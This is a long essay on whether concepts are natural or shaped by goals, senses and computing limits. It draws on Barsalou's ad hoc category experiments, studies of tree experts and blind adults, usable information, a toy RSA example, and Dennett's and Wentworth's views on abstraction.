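The two kinds of category differ much more in memory. When 20 students wrote down the first four members that came to mind, they produced about 20 different answers for the average ordinary category and 37 for the average ad hoc one. For an ordinary category, 84% of the students gave the most common answer, compared with 56% for an ad hoc one. Ad hoc categories might have more members to choose from, which would also spread the answers out. Barsalou considered this, and the next experiment partly avoids the problem because every category supplied the same number of words.

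In that experiment, 36 students in three groups each studied 48 words in twelve sets of four. One group's sets came from ordinary categories and another's from ad hoc categories, with the category's name shown before each set. The third group's sets were unrelated words. The students then wrote down all the words they could remember.

| Average per student | Ordinary categories | Ad hoc categories | Unrelated words |
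|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Sets with at least one word recalled, out of 12 | 9.42 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Words recalled from each such set, out of 4 | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.15 |
| Words recalled that were not on the list | 2.42 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

Students who studied words from ad hoc categories remembered at least one word from no more sets than students who studied unrelated words. The category did help them recall the rest of a set once they remembered one word from it. When students saw the category names, they recalled 73% of the words from ordinary categories and 59% from ad hoc ones.

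Finally, 24 students had to name a category that covered four items, and half of them first read a story that supplied a goal. One set was "get involved in local politics", "get rich", "have a garage sale" and "go to school". Its story was about Martin, who had moved to California over a year earlier and still had no good friends. On average, the labels for an ad hoc set fell into nearly six different categories among the twelve students without stories and slightly more than two among the twelve with them. Students rated the ease of finding a label for ad hoc sets at 4.29 out of 7 without a story and 6.33 with one, compared with 6.94 for ordinary categories without a story.

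Barsalou thinks this is a sensible way for a mind to work, since it would be distracting if every chair made you think of emergency firewood. He also thinks ad hoc categories are weak in memory because people rarely use them, not because of how well they follow the correlations in the world. In an unpublished experiment with B. H. Ross, people read lists of items and then had to estimate, without warning, how many had come from each category. At first they couldn't do this for ad hoc categories, though other researchers had found that people do it very well for ordinary ones. After a week of practice with the ad hoc categories, they were equally good at both.

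Later work supports the idea that such categories can become firmly established. In the recall experiment above, students with ad hoc categories added fewer false words than students with ordinary ones, but Soro and colleagues (2020) found that goal-derived categories produce false memories as readily as ordinary ones. The term "goal-derived" is broader than "ad hoc" and covers every category that serves a goal and cuts across the correlations in the world, including familiar ones such as things to pack in a suitcase.

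### Ideals and averages

People agree on the best examples of both kinds of category, but they use a different standard for each kind. In an ordinary category, the most typical member is usually the one most similar to the other members. A robin is a typical bird because it shares many features with other birds. Psychologists call this similarity family resemblance or central tendency.

In two earlier studies of categories that violate correlational structure, Barsalou had found no relation between family resemblance and typicality. The members of these categories varied along a dimension that mattered to the goal. For "things not to eat on a diet", the dimension was calories, and the more calories a food had, the better an example it was. The best example of a food to eat on a diet would have no calories, though almost no food reaches that ideal. If the foods on a dieter's list range from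 10 to 300 calories and most have around 150, the most average food has about 150 calories, but the best example is the one with 10.

Barsalou's follow-up, *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985), compared these influences directly. Central tendency was the main influence on typicality in ordinary categories but had no effect in goal-derived ones, where closeness to an ideal predicted typicality. Typicality also depended on how often something serves as a member of the category, but not on how familiar it is in general. A second experiment showed that ideals and central tendency each cause differences in typicality, and that the influences on typicality within a single category can change with context.

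Ordinary categories also use ideals, which makes it harder to divide categories neatly into those that come from the world and those that come from goals. People judge how good an example of a vegetable something is partly by how nutritious it is. In *Tall Is Typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) found that tree experts rated trees as good examples according to ideals, such as being tall, and not according to how average the trees were.

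None of this gives the experts a different category of trees, because they can agree with novices about which plants are trees and still disagree about which tree is best. The natural abstraction hypothesis is mainly about agreement on what belongs to a category. But the disagreement about which tree is best matters when someone asks for "a tree", because the plant they get may depend on the other person's ideals.

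### The same trees and foods, sorted in different ways

An ad hoc category usually lasts only as long as the occasion, but an occupation gives someone much the same goals for years, which might affect their concepts more deeply. Medin, Lynch, Coley and colleagues (1997) tested this in *Categorization and Reasoning among Tree Experts* by asking taxonomists, landscapers and park tree maintenance workers from the Chicago area to sort the same local trees into groups.

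The taxonomists and maintenance workers both relied on the trees' form and structure, but they weighted particular features differently. The landscapers grouped trees largely by their uses in planting, so the same trees ended up in different groups. The landscapers' groups are the clearest evidence here that a lasting goal can change how an expert categorises a whole domain.

The experimenters then asked the experts to reason about which trees would share an unfamiliar biological property. The taxonomists and maintenance workers answered in line with the groups they had made, but the landscapers did not. The landscapers evidently knew that a tree's usefulness on a street is a poor guide to its biology. The genus, the level of "oak" or "maple", had a special role for all three groups. A landscaper has two ways of sorting trees and uses the one that suits the question, as Wentworth would expect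 of a capable mind with many uses for the same domain.

Even where experts share categories, they don't always use them the same way. In *Expertise and category-based induction*, Proffitt, Coley and Medin (2000) asked the same three kinds of expert about new tree diseases, such as which of two diseases would affect more other kinds of trees. Standard psychological models predict American college students' answers well from the trees' similarity and categories. The experts also used what they knew about ecology and causes. An expert who knows how a disease spreads has less need to rely on a category, whatever goal it serves.

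Ross and Murphy (1999), in *Food for Thought*, found that most people with no special training also classify foods in the same two ways, by kind, such as meats and vegetables, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. When participants sorted foods freely, they mostly sorted them by kind, but occasions had some influence. Occasion categories came to mind less easily than kinds but more easily than new ad hoc categories, which fits the explanation that categories become established through use.

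People also used the two systems for different inferences, relying more on kind to infer what a food contains and more on occasion to infer when people eat it. For example, someone who learns that cereal contains an unusual enzyme might expect to find it in noodles too, but someone who learns that a village serves cereal at a certain ceremony might expect to see bacon there too.

This shows fairly directly that a category is good relative to a question, because neither "grain" nor "breakfast food" is better for both questions. Both categories pick out real regularities, so it doesn't show that either is less real. The regularity behind "breakfast food" exists only because people customarily eat certain foods in the morning, but a visitor who had never heard of breakfast could learn the category by watching people eat, just as a capable player on the pixel board could learn about the rim by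 watching its opponent.

### Planning with part of a maze

The tree and food studies are about categories that people keep for years. Ho, Abel, Correa and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, studied summaries that people make for a single task. Their co-author Michael Littman had helped put the five kinds of state abstraction in order.

Participants moved a marker through a maze to a goal while avoiding obstacles. The researchers proposed that people don't plan with the whole maze in mind. They plan with a simplified version that contains only some of the obstacles, which the paper calls a construal. The value of a construal is

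value = (how well the resulting plan works in the real maze) − (the cost of keeping the construal in mind),

and the cost rises with the number of obstacles included. Suppose there are seven obstacles, each one costs 1 to keep in mind, and each step through the maze also costs 1. A plan that ignores all the obstacles runs into a wall and takes 24 steps, for a value of −24. A plan that takes account of all seven takes 14 steps and has a value of −21. If only two of the obstacles block the direct route, a plan based on those two also takes 14 steps and has a value of −16, so it is the best choice.

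Participants reported being more aware of the obstacles that the model included, and they remembered those obstacles better when tested. Two people in the same maze with different destinations should therefore end up with different representations of it, even though they have the same kind of eyes and see the same screen.

This is good but limited evidence for goal dependence. The obstacles were already separate shapes on a screen, so participants only had to leave some of them out. They didn't need to divide the maze into unfamiliar parts, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have done so if it had helped them.

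### Whether goals create categories or combine existing ones

These studies can be read as showing that goals create categories. The finding about ideals supports this reading most strongly. If goals only highlighted groups that were already there, the best member of a group should still be the one most like the others, but in goal-derived categories it isn't. The labelling experiment also fits, because most people didn't see "ways to make friends" in the four items until they knew about Martin.

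A second reading is that goals select and combine concepts that people already share, so that "things to save from a fire" is built from "child", "pet" and "photograph". Barsalou himself suggests that people often make a new category by changing an old one. Someone furnishing an office adds a property to "desk" to get "desk with a large surface", and a dieter removes one from "salad" to get "salad without dressing". He also suggests that people looking for a restaurant with a view of the sunset go through the restaurants they know and check each one for large windows facing west. In a 1991 paper he extended this to planning. The concept of a trip has slots for a destination, transport and luggage, and a goal sets requirements for each slot, such as a destination reachable by train.

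This reading makes the students' agreement easier to explain. Hardly any of them can have had practice in escaping from the Mafia, yet they ranked the ways to do it very similarly. If each student had made up the category from nothing, one would expect more disagreement. They could agree because they all knew what Reno and Mexico were and could work out how easy it would be to find Roy there. The labelling experiment also supports the first reading less than it seems to. Even without stories, students found a label for the ad hoc sets 83% of the time, against 31% for sets of random words. They could see several possible groupings, and the goal mostly determined which one they used.

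So the second reading seems the better account of how adults build a category on the spot. But accepting it means conceding more to the critics than it might appear. Suppose two people describe things with the same 20 yes-or-no properties, and each can make a category by requiring, forbidding or ignoring each property. That allows 3²⁰ categories, or about 3.5 billion, so two people with different goals could easily never build the same one.

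The ingredients also differ in how much they depend on goals. Several of the ad hoc categories in the 1983 experiments, such as "things that can float" and "things that are poisonous", rest on physical properties that an observer with different interests could measure. But whether a photograph is worth saving depends on who is asking. Some of the apparently basic concepts in the fire example also have purposes built into them. A pet is an animal that someone keeps for company, and people make photographs to have pictures. Barsalou counts "food" as a goal-derived category too, one so useful that the language has a word for it. If so, part of the shared vocabulary consists of categories that earlier goals produced and repetition made permanent, much as a week of practice did in the unpublished experiment.

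This is a problem for the claim that minds don't use arbitrary blends of natural concepts. A defender can reply that blends such as "things to take from a fire" are temporary and that the lasting concepts are the natural ones. The memory results give this reply some support, but the difference in memory disappears with practice, so it can't be what distinguishes natural concepts from the rest.

Casasanto and Lupyan (2015), in *All Concepts Are Ad Hoc Concepts*, challenge the distinction by arguing that people construct every concept afresh to suit the situation, so that even "bird" is never quite the same twice. Barsalou had made a similar point about variability in the 1980s, but he thinks it's a mistake to equate being variable with being ad hoc. A person's idea of a bird may shift from day to day and still follow the correlations among feathers, flight and nests, whereas the things to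 take from a fire have no such correlations. This seems right, and the labelling experiment supports him, since students could find the ordinary categories without a story.

It is harder to tell how far the shared ingredients extend beyond the people in these studies, who were mostly American students. Atran, Estin and colleagues compared Maya people who live by managing the forest with Americans from an industrial society. Both groups privileged generic species, the level of everyday kinds such as "oak" and "robin", and the differences between the groups were secondary. But the researchers favour the explanation that people have a special way of thinking about living things, which is partly independent of experience and may be a product of human evolution. If they are right, the groups agree partly because of what human minds have in common, and another kind of mind might not agree with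 them.

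## How a learner's senses limit the concepts it can form

The people who sorted trees and foods had different purposes but much the same eyes and hands. A mind with different senses would start from different data, whatever its goals. The premise of this objection comes from Wentworth himself, who said in the exchange about the single gas molecule that an observer's instruments determine what it can tell apart.

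One critic used S for the set of partitions that an observer can track with its senses. Observers with different receptors have different sets, so they may form different summaries. If an observer cares about something it can't work out from S at all, it can't form a useful summary of that thing. The critic thought this would be uncommon among animals, because evolution would not have favored a goal that an animal's senses couldn't help it pursue.

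### The two cameras

Harwood's two learners in *Abstractions are not Natural*, identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, make the loss easy to measure. Suppose a panel is equally likely to be dark red, dark blue, yellow or pale blue. The two dark colours come out as the same grey in black and white, and so do the two light ones. The colour camera then gives two bits of information about the panel and the black-and-white camera gives one. Thinking harder doesn't recover the missing bit, because for any function f of a sensor reading R,

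I(world; f(R)) ≤ I(world; R).

Harwood thinks the same is true of almost any concept. Someone born with much blurrier senses would lack many concepts that seem natural to us, and a person who could only smell would presumably form different concepts from a sighted person who couldn't smell.

But he also gave both learners the same freedom to explore, which weakens the example. If the black-and-white learner finds a piece of red glass and holds it in front of the lens, the blues darken much more than the red and the yellow. One picture with the glass and one without together contain both bits. Photographers made some of the first colour pictures this way, combining three black-and-white exposures taken through red, green and blue filters. The inequality limits what a learner can get from a given set of readings, but an active learner can often collect different readings.

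### States that predict their own future

Physicists have a similar dispute about whether macrostates are facts about a system or only reflect our ignorance of its molecules. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, argue that macrostates are both objective and subjective. They find the pure ignorance view absurd, since losing track of an ice cube's molecules doesn't make it melt. But they accept that the choice of which variables to observe is subjective. Whether those variables are enough to predict their own future is objective, because it depends only on how the system behaves.

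Their method starts from whatever the observer measures. Two histories of measurements go into the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything the observer will measure later:

P[future | history 1] = P[future | history 2].

They show that this gives the coarsest states that predict the observer's measurements as well as possible, and that each set of variables has only one such set of states.

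Suppose a lighthouse lamp turns once every three seconds and an observer with a light meter takes a reading every second. The readings run flash, dark, dark, flash, dark, dark. She can't predict the next reading from a dark reading alone, but she can from the last two readings. She therefore needs three states, and she can infer that something in the tower goes through a cycle of three steps, though she has never seen it. A second observer has no light meter but hears the machinery click once per turn, and she arrives at the same three states from the clicks.

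Now suppose the flashes alternate between red and white. An observer with a colour camera needs six states, while the one with the light meter still needs only three, however long she watches, because colour doesn't affect her readings. Neither observer has made a mistake, and their summaries are consistent, since ignoring colour turns the six states into the three.

How quickly an observer can take measurements also affects which concepts it can form. Shalizi and Moore calculate that a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature has 33.3 bits of uncertainty in its internal energy, and that measuring this energy removes 28.9 bits of the uncertainty about a reading one millisecond later. Someone who measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year learns nothing that helps predict next year's reading, so their best summary puts all readings in a single state.

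When the states an observer can measure are too coarse to predict well, scientists look for another variable. For example, a magnet's response depends on its whole history of magnetic fields, but someone who can also measure its magnetization can ignore that history. Shalizi and Moore write that observers normally propose extra variables, try to build instruments to measure them, and stop when the variables are enough to predict their own future values. Shalizi and Moore also warn that the missing variable may be impossible to measure.

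### Instruments and the people who build them

Wentworth's main reply to the objection from senses depends on this kind of inquiry. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel spread sunlight with a prism, put thermometers in the different colours and found the greatest heating just beyond the red, where he could see no light. Infrared was outside his S, but he could detect it with a thermometer, which was inside his S.

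The critic accepted the reply and restated it more precisely. If the same laws connect what an agent can sense with what it can't, the agent can use S, the set of partitions it can sense, to form correct hypotheses about other partitions. It can also build something like a thermal camera to track them almost as easily as if it had been born with the ability. It has reasons to keep adding partitions, because its survival might one day depend on the position of a single electron. Two agents that started with different senses would then end up with similar enlarged sets. The critic thought this sounded reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments, and his exchange with Wentworth contains none.

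Another critic, who has a background in physics, doubts that instruments free us from the limits of our senses. A thermometer takes a little heat from the bath it measures, and a finger deforms the surface it feels. Every observation is a physical interaction at some scale of energy, so data always depend on how they were collected. People also design instruments to suit their own senses and theories. Cameras record roughly the band of light that human eyes respond to, and microphones the range of human hearing. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because their theory already predicted the Higgs boson and indicated which energies to search. On this view, pooling the data from all our instruments gives a fuller picture of the world as people measure it, but a civilization with other senses and theories might have built different instruments and collected different data.

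She is surely right about existing collections of data, and that offers a simple explanation of why neural networks trained on them resemble one another. Her argument is weaker as a case that capable observers would never agree. Each instrument has a limited view, but observers can compare instruments that work in quite different ways, as Herschel did with his eyes and his thermometers. Instruments can also detect things their builders did not expect. In the early 1930s Karl Jansky, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, picked up radio waves from the Milky Way while looking for sources of static on radio telephone calls. Her argument does still show that theories and senses affect the order in which people find things.

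### What people born blind know about appearance

Studying people blind from birth can test how much one missing sense changes a person's concepts. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He supposed that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. The participants sorted 30 cards with the names of animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then compared how often people in each group put each pair of animals together.

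| | Shape | Skin texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the blind and sighted groups | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Average correlation of one sighted person with the sighted group | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Average correlation of one blind person with the sighted group | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| How consistently sighted people named their piles (0 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted participants both separated birds, sea animals and four-legged land animals, but they differed more over detail. Sighted participants put the polar bear, the sheep and the swan together as white, while blind participants made no such colour groups. In another task, half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, while more than 95% of the sighted participants said skin. For sharks, 55% of the blind participants said scales and 75% of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do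 have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

The shark answers suggest that the blind participants inferred texture from the kind of animal, reasoning that a shark is a fish and fish have scales. They did the same with shape. Given a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich, most of them picked the giraffe as the odd one out, while most sighted people picked the parrot. If they had mainly memorized sighted people's descriptions, they should have done best on colour, which sighted people describe most easily. They did worst on it, perhaps because colour is hard to infer from an animal's kind. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied that everyday language doesn't help people learn the typical colours of animals. If so, the result reflects what sighted people mention more than how blind people learn.

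Animals may be an unusually hard case. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* also reports that blind and sighted people's similarity judgements differ more for birds and mammals than for places such as swamps and bays. Its explanation is that sighted people in industrial societies compare animals largely by their looks, whereas experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behaviour and ecology. So part of the gap may arise because most city dwellers know little about animals beyond their appearance.

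Other studies found that blind people know a lot about vision. Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) had 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people judge the similarity of 2,041 pairs of verbs for seeing, touching, giving off light and other events. Both groups distinguished staring from peeking by duration and intensity, and flashing from glowing by intensity and rhythm. Blind people also know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to a *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts.

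In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer and colleagues compared knowing an object's colour with understanding how colour works. Blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to know that bananas are yellow. But both groups judged that two things of the same natural kind are more likely to share a colour than two manufactured things such as cars. They also made similar judgements about objects the researchers had invented.

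Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably count this as evidence that a missing sense leaves much of a person's conceptual structure intact. But it isn't a clean test, because blind people have human brains and can learn about the visible world from the sighted people they talk to. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 blind and 59 sighted adults gave closely matching estimates of how many colours various objects would have, and a text-only version of the language model GPT-4 gave similar but not identical estimates. All three had access to what sighted people say and write. A species that had never had eyes would have to learn about colour some other way.

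A commenter on Harwood's essay offered deaf-blind people as a counterexample to his argument. Some of them use Tadoma, a method of following speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face and throat, and Helen Keller learned to speak with the help of touch. The commenter concluded that deaf-blind people can handle all the abstractions other people can, perhaps with a different inner representation. "All" goes further than the evidence, given what the blind participants didn't know about animals. But Keller's case shows that a person with very limited sensory input can learn an enormous range of concepts from people who already have them.

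### Knowing that a variable exists and knowing its value

Wentworth's definition of abstraction keeps the information about a thing that is relevant far away. A reader objected that this covers only outward appearances. For example, a nail made from a suitable alloy could match an iron one in colour and weight, and nobody could tell them apart from across the room. Wentworth gave the DNA of a tree species as a counterexample. It is hidden inside the cells, but trees miles apart have nearly the same sequence because they inherited it from common ancestors.

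Long before anyone could read that sequence, people had worked out that something must carry whatever makes the trees so alike and able to interbreed. Biologists later identified the carrier as DNA and took decades more to read it. Wentworth distinguishes realizing that a variable exists from knowing its value. Similarly, one can understand that a gas's future depends only on its pressure, volume and temperature without having measured any of them.

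This distinction fits the colour studies well. Blind adults know that animals have colours, that members of a species tend to share one, and that there is usually a reason for it, but they often don't know which colour it is. Medical Xpress' *Blind people can't see color, but understand it the same way* (2021) gives two explanations for the colour of polar bears, that they are white to blend in or black to absorb heat. In both explanations, colour is the same kind of variable with the same sort of cause, and only its value differs.

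Defenders have a reply to the objection that a learner's senses limit its concepts, but it does not work for every concept. Only people who know animals' colors can form the group "white animal". Limited observation can also produce groupings that cut across better ones. Whitebark pine grows as a sprawling shrub on harsh high ground and as an upright tree elsewhere, and a few other species can grow as the same kind of shrub. Someone who could see only the overall shape would lump several species together and split whitebark pine in two. One reader of Wentworth's work said that anyone who looks at more features will need the species to explain what these plants have in common. That is probably right, but another reader objected that most people never look so closely, and thought that concepts should fit what people can observe.

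### When different senses lead to the same concepts

A learner's senses permanently limit what it can learn about something only when that thing has no effect on anything the learner can detect, directly or with instruments it could build. The colour of the lighthouse flashes is one example for an observer with only a light meter. Such cases seem rare in the physical world, because most things affect something else. Astronomers have never seen dark matter, but its gravity moves stars they can see, so they know it exists without knowing what it is made of.

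In other cases, the senses affect how long a learner takes to reach a concept, which can matter nearly as much. The blind adults in the animal study were about 30 years old on average and could have asked a sighted friend the colour of a flamingo at any time, but most had little reason to. Wentworth's reply requires minds to be more capable where their senses differ more, and to want the concept enough to do the work of learning it. A learner that lacks the right sense has to use inference instead, and some inferences take far more computation than any learner has.

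## How computing limits change what counts as structure

The learner with the black-and-white camera lacks one bit about the coloured panel, which no amount of thinking can supply. A code-breaker with an intercepted message has all the bits but may still learn nothing, because working out the message would take longer than she will live. Most definitions of abstraction in this debate rest on mutual information, which does not reflect this difficulty because it measures what a reader with unlimited time and memory could work out.

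### Information that a reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on the reader. Suppose a reader sees some data X and has to give probabilities for an outcome Y. She pays −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability she gave to what actually happened. A probability of one half costs her 1 bit, a quarter costs 2, and certainty costs nothing if she was right. Let V be the class of prediction methods she is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost that any method in V achieves with X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average cost without it. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

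I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

V must meet one condition. If one of its methods gives a prediction for some value of X, V must also contain a method that gives that same prediction for every value of X. The reader can then always ignore X, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed spread, usable information is the amount of variation in Y that the best line explains.

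Suppose two switches control a light on a staircase, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is independently up half the time. Together the switches have 1 bit of mutual information with the light. But a person who can see only one switch has no usable information about the light, because it is on half the time whichever way that switch points. If a friend looks at both switches and writes "same" or "different" on a card, she can predict the light perfectly from the card, so her usable information rises from 0 bits to 1.

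Mutual information cannot rise in this way. The card is a function of the switches, so I(card; light) ≤ I(switches; light). The same inequality limited the learner with the black-and-white camera. Xu and colleagues say that their measure violates it and that computation can create usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more carefully that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Mutual information is still the upper limit on usable information, at least for a reader who knows how often each outcome occurs, and processing can bring her closer to that limit.

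Usable information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other, whereas mutual information is symmetric. It's easy to multiply two 300-digit primes and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard to recover them from the product. So a reader with limited computing power can work out the whole product from the primes but can learn very little about the primes from the product.

The amount of data a learner has also matters. Learners usually have to estimate from a sample how informative one thing is about another, which is notoriously difficult for mutual information when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues proved that a learner can estimate usable information reliably if V is not too rich. The error typically halves when the sample grows fourfold. A richer V needs more examples for a reliable estimate, so a learner with few examples may do better with crude methods,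 although a very simple V may miss the relationship altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that usable information depends on a learner's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to favour, as well as on how complex its methods can be.

### One encrypted bit

Encryption shows how large the gap between the two measures can be. In RSA, a widely used scheme, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can easily decrypt it. Suppose the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. To send a yes or a no, the sender picks a random number below 33, even for yes and odd for no, cubes it, and sends the remainder after dividing by 33. If she picks 8, its cube is 512 and she sends 17. She has to pick at random because if she always used one number for yes and another for no, an eavesdropper could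 encrypt both and compare.

No other number below 33 gives 17, so the ciphertext (the encrypted message) and the public key together determine the answer. If yes and no are equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit. With numbers this small, anyone can find the 8 by trying every possibility. Real keys have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how an ordinary computer could recover the message in a reasonable time. Cryptographers believe that no such method exists, though they have not proved it. If they are right, a polynomial-time reader, whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the key, can do hardly better than guess, so her usable information is about 0.

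Now suppose somebody gives her the secret key, 7. She raises 17 to the seventh power, divides by 33, gets a remainder of 8 and knows that the answer is yes. The secret key can be worked out from the public one. Since 33 is 3 × 11, the calculation starts with (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, and 7 is the number whose product with 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The secret key therefore adds no classical information for a reader who has the public key, yet her usable information rises from about 0 bits to 1. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which also uses decryption as an example, calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization" of classical information.

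The example works only if each message comes with a fresh pair of keys. With one fixed pair, V would contain a method with the secret key built in, and the definition always uses the best method in V, however hard it is to find. Usable information therefore measures what a reader could do with the best method she is able to run, but does not count the difficulty of finding it. This omission is serious when the reader is a learner, who has to find her methods herself.

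### One process with models of different sizes

An ordinary process, like information that cryptographers have scrambled on purpose, can be simple in one kind of model and complicated in another. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, the physicist Crutchfield (1994) argued that whether an observer finds a process ordered, random or complex depends on the observer's data, memory and time, and even more on the kind of model the observer uses. Crutchfield helped develop the method that Shalizi and Moore used to sort histories into states.

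One of his examples amounts to a game in which someone flips a fair coin repeatedly. After each flip she announces 0 if the last two flips were tails then heads, and 1 otherwise. A listener who hears only the announcements tries to predict the next one.

| Number of 1s since the last 0 | Chance that the next announcement is 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 2/5 |
| n | n / (2(n + 1)) |

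Right after a 0, the last flip was heads, so another 0 can't follow. As the run of 1s gets longer, it becomes more likely that the last flip was tails, and the chance of a 0 rises towards one half. This chance is different for every run length, so a listener whose model is a list of states needs infinitely many. With a counter, she needs only one state, because she can add 1 to the counter whenever she hears a 1 and reset it when she hears a 0. Without the counter, she needs infinitely many states to predict the announcements as well as possible, even if she knows that the process has just two hidden states, heads and tails.

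This damages the natural abstraction hypothesis less than it seems to. The listener is ten or more 1s into a run less than 0.6% of the time, so she predicts almost as well if she treats all such runs as the same. The counter and the infinite list also make the same distinctions between histories, because the counter's value determines the state. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that no smaller set of states predicts as accurately. The two listeners therefore disagree about how large the model is, but not about which histories belong together.

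In a second example, limited observers disagree about the content as well. The logistic map is a simple equation that biologists have used to model population size from year to year. At one setting, on the edge of chaos, an observer who records 1 for a high value and 0 for a low one gets a sequence that begins 1011101010111011. A short rule that starts with A = 0 and B = 1 produces the whole sequence. At each step, the new A is two copies of the old B, and the new B is the old B followed by the old A, so B grows from 1 to 10, then 1011, then 10111010.

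An observer who knows this rule can predict every digit. An observer whose model has two states can learn that every other digit is 1, but the remaining digits look like flips of a coin that lands on 0 two times in three. With four states, only every fourth digit looks random, and with 1,024 states, only every 1,024th does. Any model with a finite number of states leaves some digits looking random, even though the rule determines all of them.

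Crutchfield thinks an observer should change to a new kind of model when its current one no longer fits in its memory. If it never changes, some perfectly regular part of its environment will look random to it forever. He says this may be no disadvantage, since houseflies and humans live in the same environment. Even a better kind of model needs slowly increasing memory, because its counter needs more digits as the run gets longer.

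He also points out that there is no neutral way to measure how much structure something has, because the length of the best description depends on the language. A regularity with a short description in one language can need a very long one in another. According to *Natural Information Processing*, which comments on his paper, researchers once looked for the one correct measure of complexity and now choose a measure to suit their question and assumptions.

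### The cost of an error

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked when a pattern is real and when it exists only in the observer's mind. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, where groups of ten black and ten white dots alternate to form bars. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If noise flips a quarter of the dots, an efficiently coded list of the exceptions takes roughly 730 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. At 50% noise, the list of exceptions alone takes 900 bits, and nothing remains of the pattern.

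For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone can find it. But the same data can contain several real patterns, and an observer has to choose which to use. In his example, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern that is often wrong, while Brown has found a complicated one that is wrong only 5% of the time.

Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and each bet wins or loses a dollar. Jones makes 50 cents a bet on average and Brown makes 90 cents. If Jones can place two bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, Jones makes a dollar to Brown's 90 cents and has the better pattern. If a wrong bet costs five dollars instead of one, Jones loses 50 cents a bet while Brown makes 70 cents. Which pattern is better depends on the bettor's speed and the cost of a wrong bet, even though the data are the same.

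Dennett says that evolution and culture make many of these choices for us. He borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

Another of his examples shows that a pattern can save computation even when nothing about the system is unknown. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off, and each cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. A glider is a pattern of five cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. To predict where a glider will be on an empty grid after 400 steps, you can divide by four and move it 100 squares along the diagonal. If you calculate the cells instead, you have to update about 25 of them at each step, or about 10,000 updates in total.

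Nothing in Conway's Game of Life is hidden or random. An observer who knows the starting grid has enough information to work out everything that will ever happen, whereas in a real gas, collisions wipe out what an observer knows about the details. The only reason to have the concept of a glider is that it saves work. Someone could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar patterns, and an observer who recognized it could predict its next move by thinking about chess instead of calculating trillions of cells. The prediction could be wrong, because stray debris on the grid can break the machine.

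Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist version of Dennett's view, in which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can compute the interpretation. This depends less on the observer's interests, but a short program can take a very long time to run. A program that decrypts a message by trying every possible key until the result makes sense is only a few lines long, but with a key of the length used in practice, it would run for longer than the universe has existed.

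### Whether an encrypted summary is still an abstraction

A reader of *What is Abstraction?* asked Wentworth whether you still have an abstraction if you throw away the unnecessary information about a system, encrypt the rest, and supply the key as the solution to an NP-hard problem. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving such problems. By Wentworth's definition the result is still an abstraction, because it keeps exactly the relevant information.

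In answering this question, Wentworth admitted that he had assumed unlimited computing power. He suggested replacing ordinary probability with something like logical induction, which assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical claims before one has had time to work them out. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the billionth digit of pi can sensibly give each possible digit a chance of one tenth, even though mathematics fixes the answer. Similarly, a reader with limited computing power gives yes and no equal chances after seeing the ciphertext. Wentworth expected that under such a theory, anything too scrambled to use would no longer count as an abstraction.

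He may well be right about the form of the theory. Usable information can replace mutual information throughout his definitions, and a summary is then sufficient if the methods in V predict as well from it as from the full data. But every definition then includes V, which describes the observer.

Wentworth and Lorell prove their translation theorem without any limit on computing, so the function that turns Bob's variable into Alice's natural latent could be infeasible to compute. Suppose Alice's latent is the genome of a tree species, and Bob's is the same genome scrambled by a procedure that nobody can reverse. Bob's variable determines the genome, so it mediates just as well, and Alice's latent is a function of his, but she can't compute that function.

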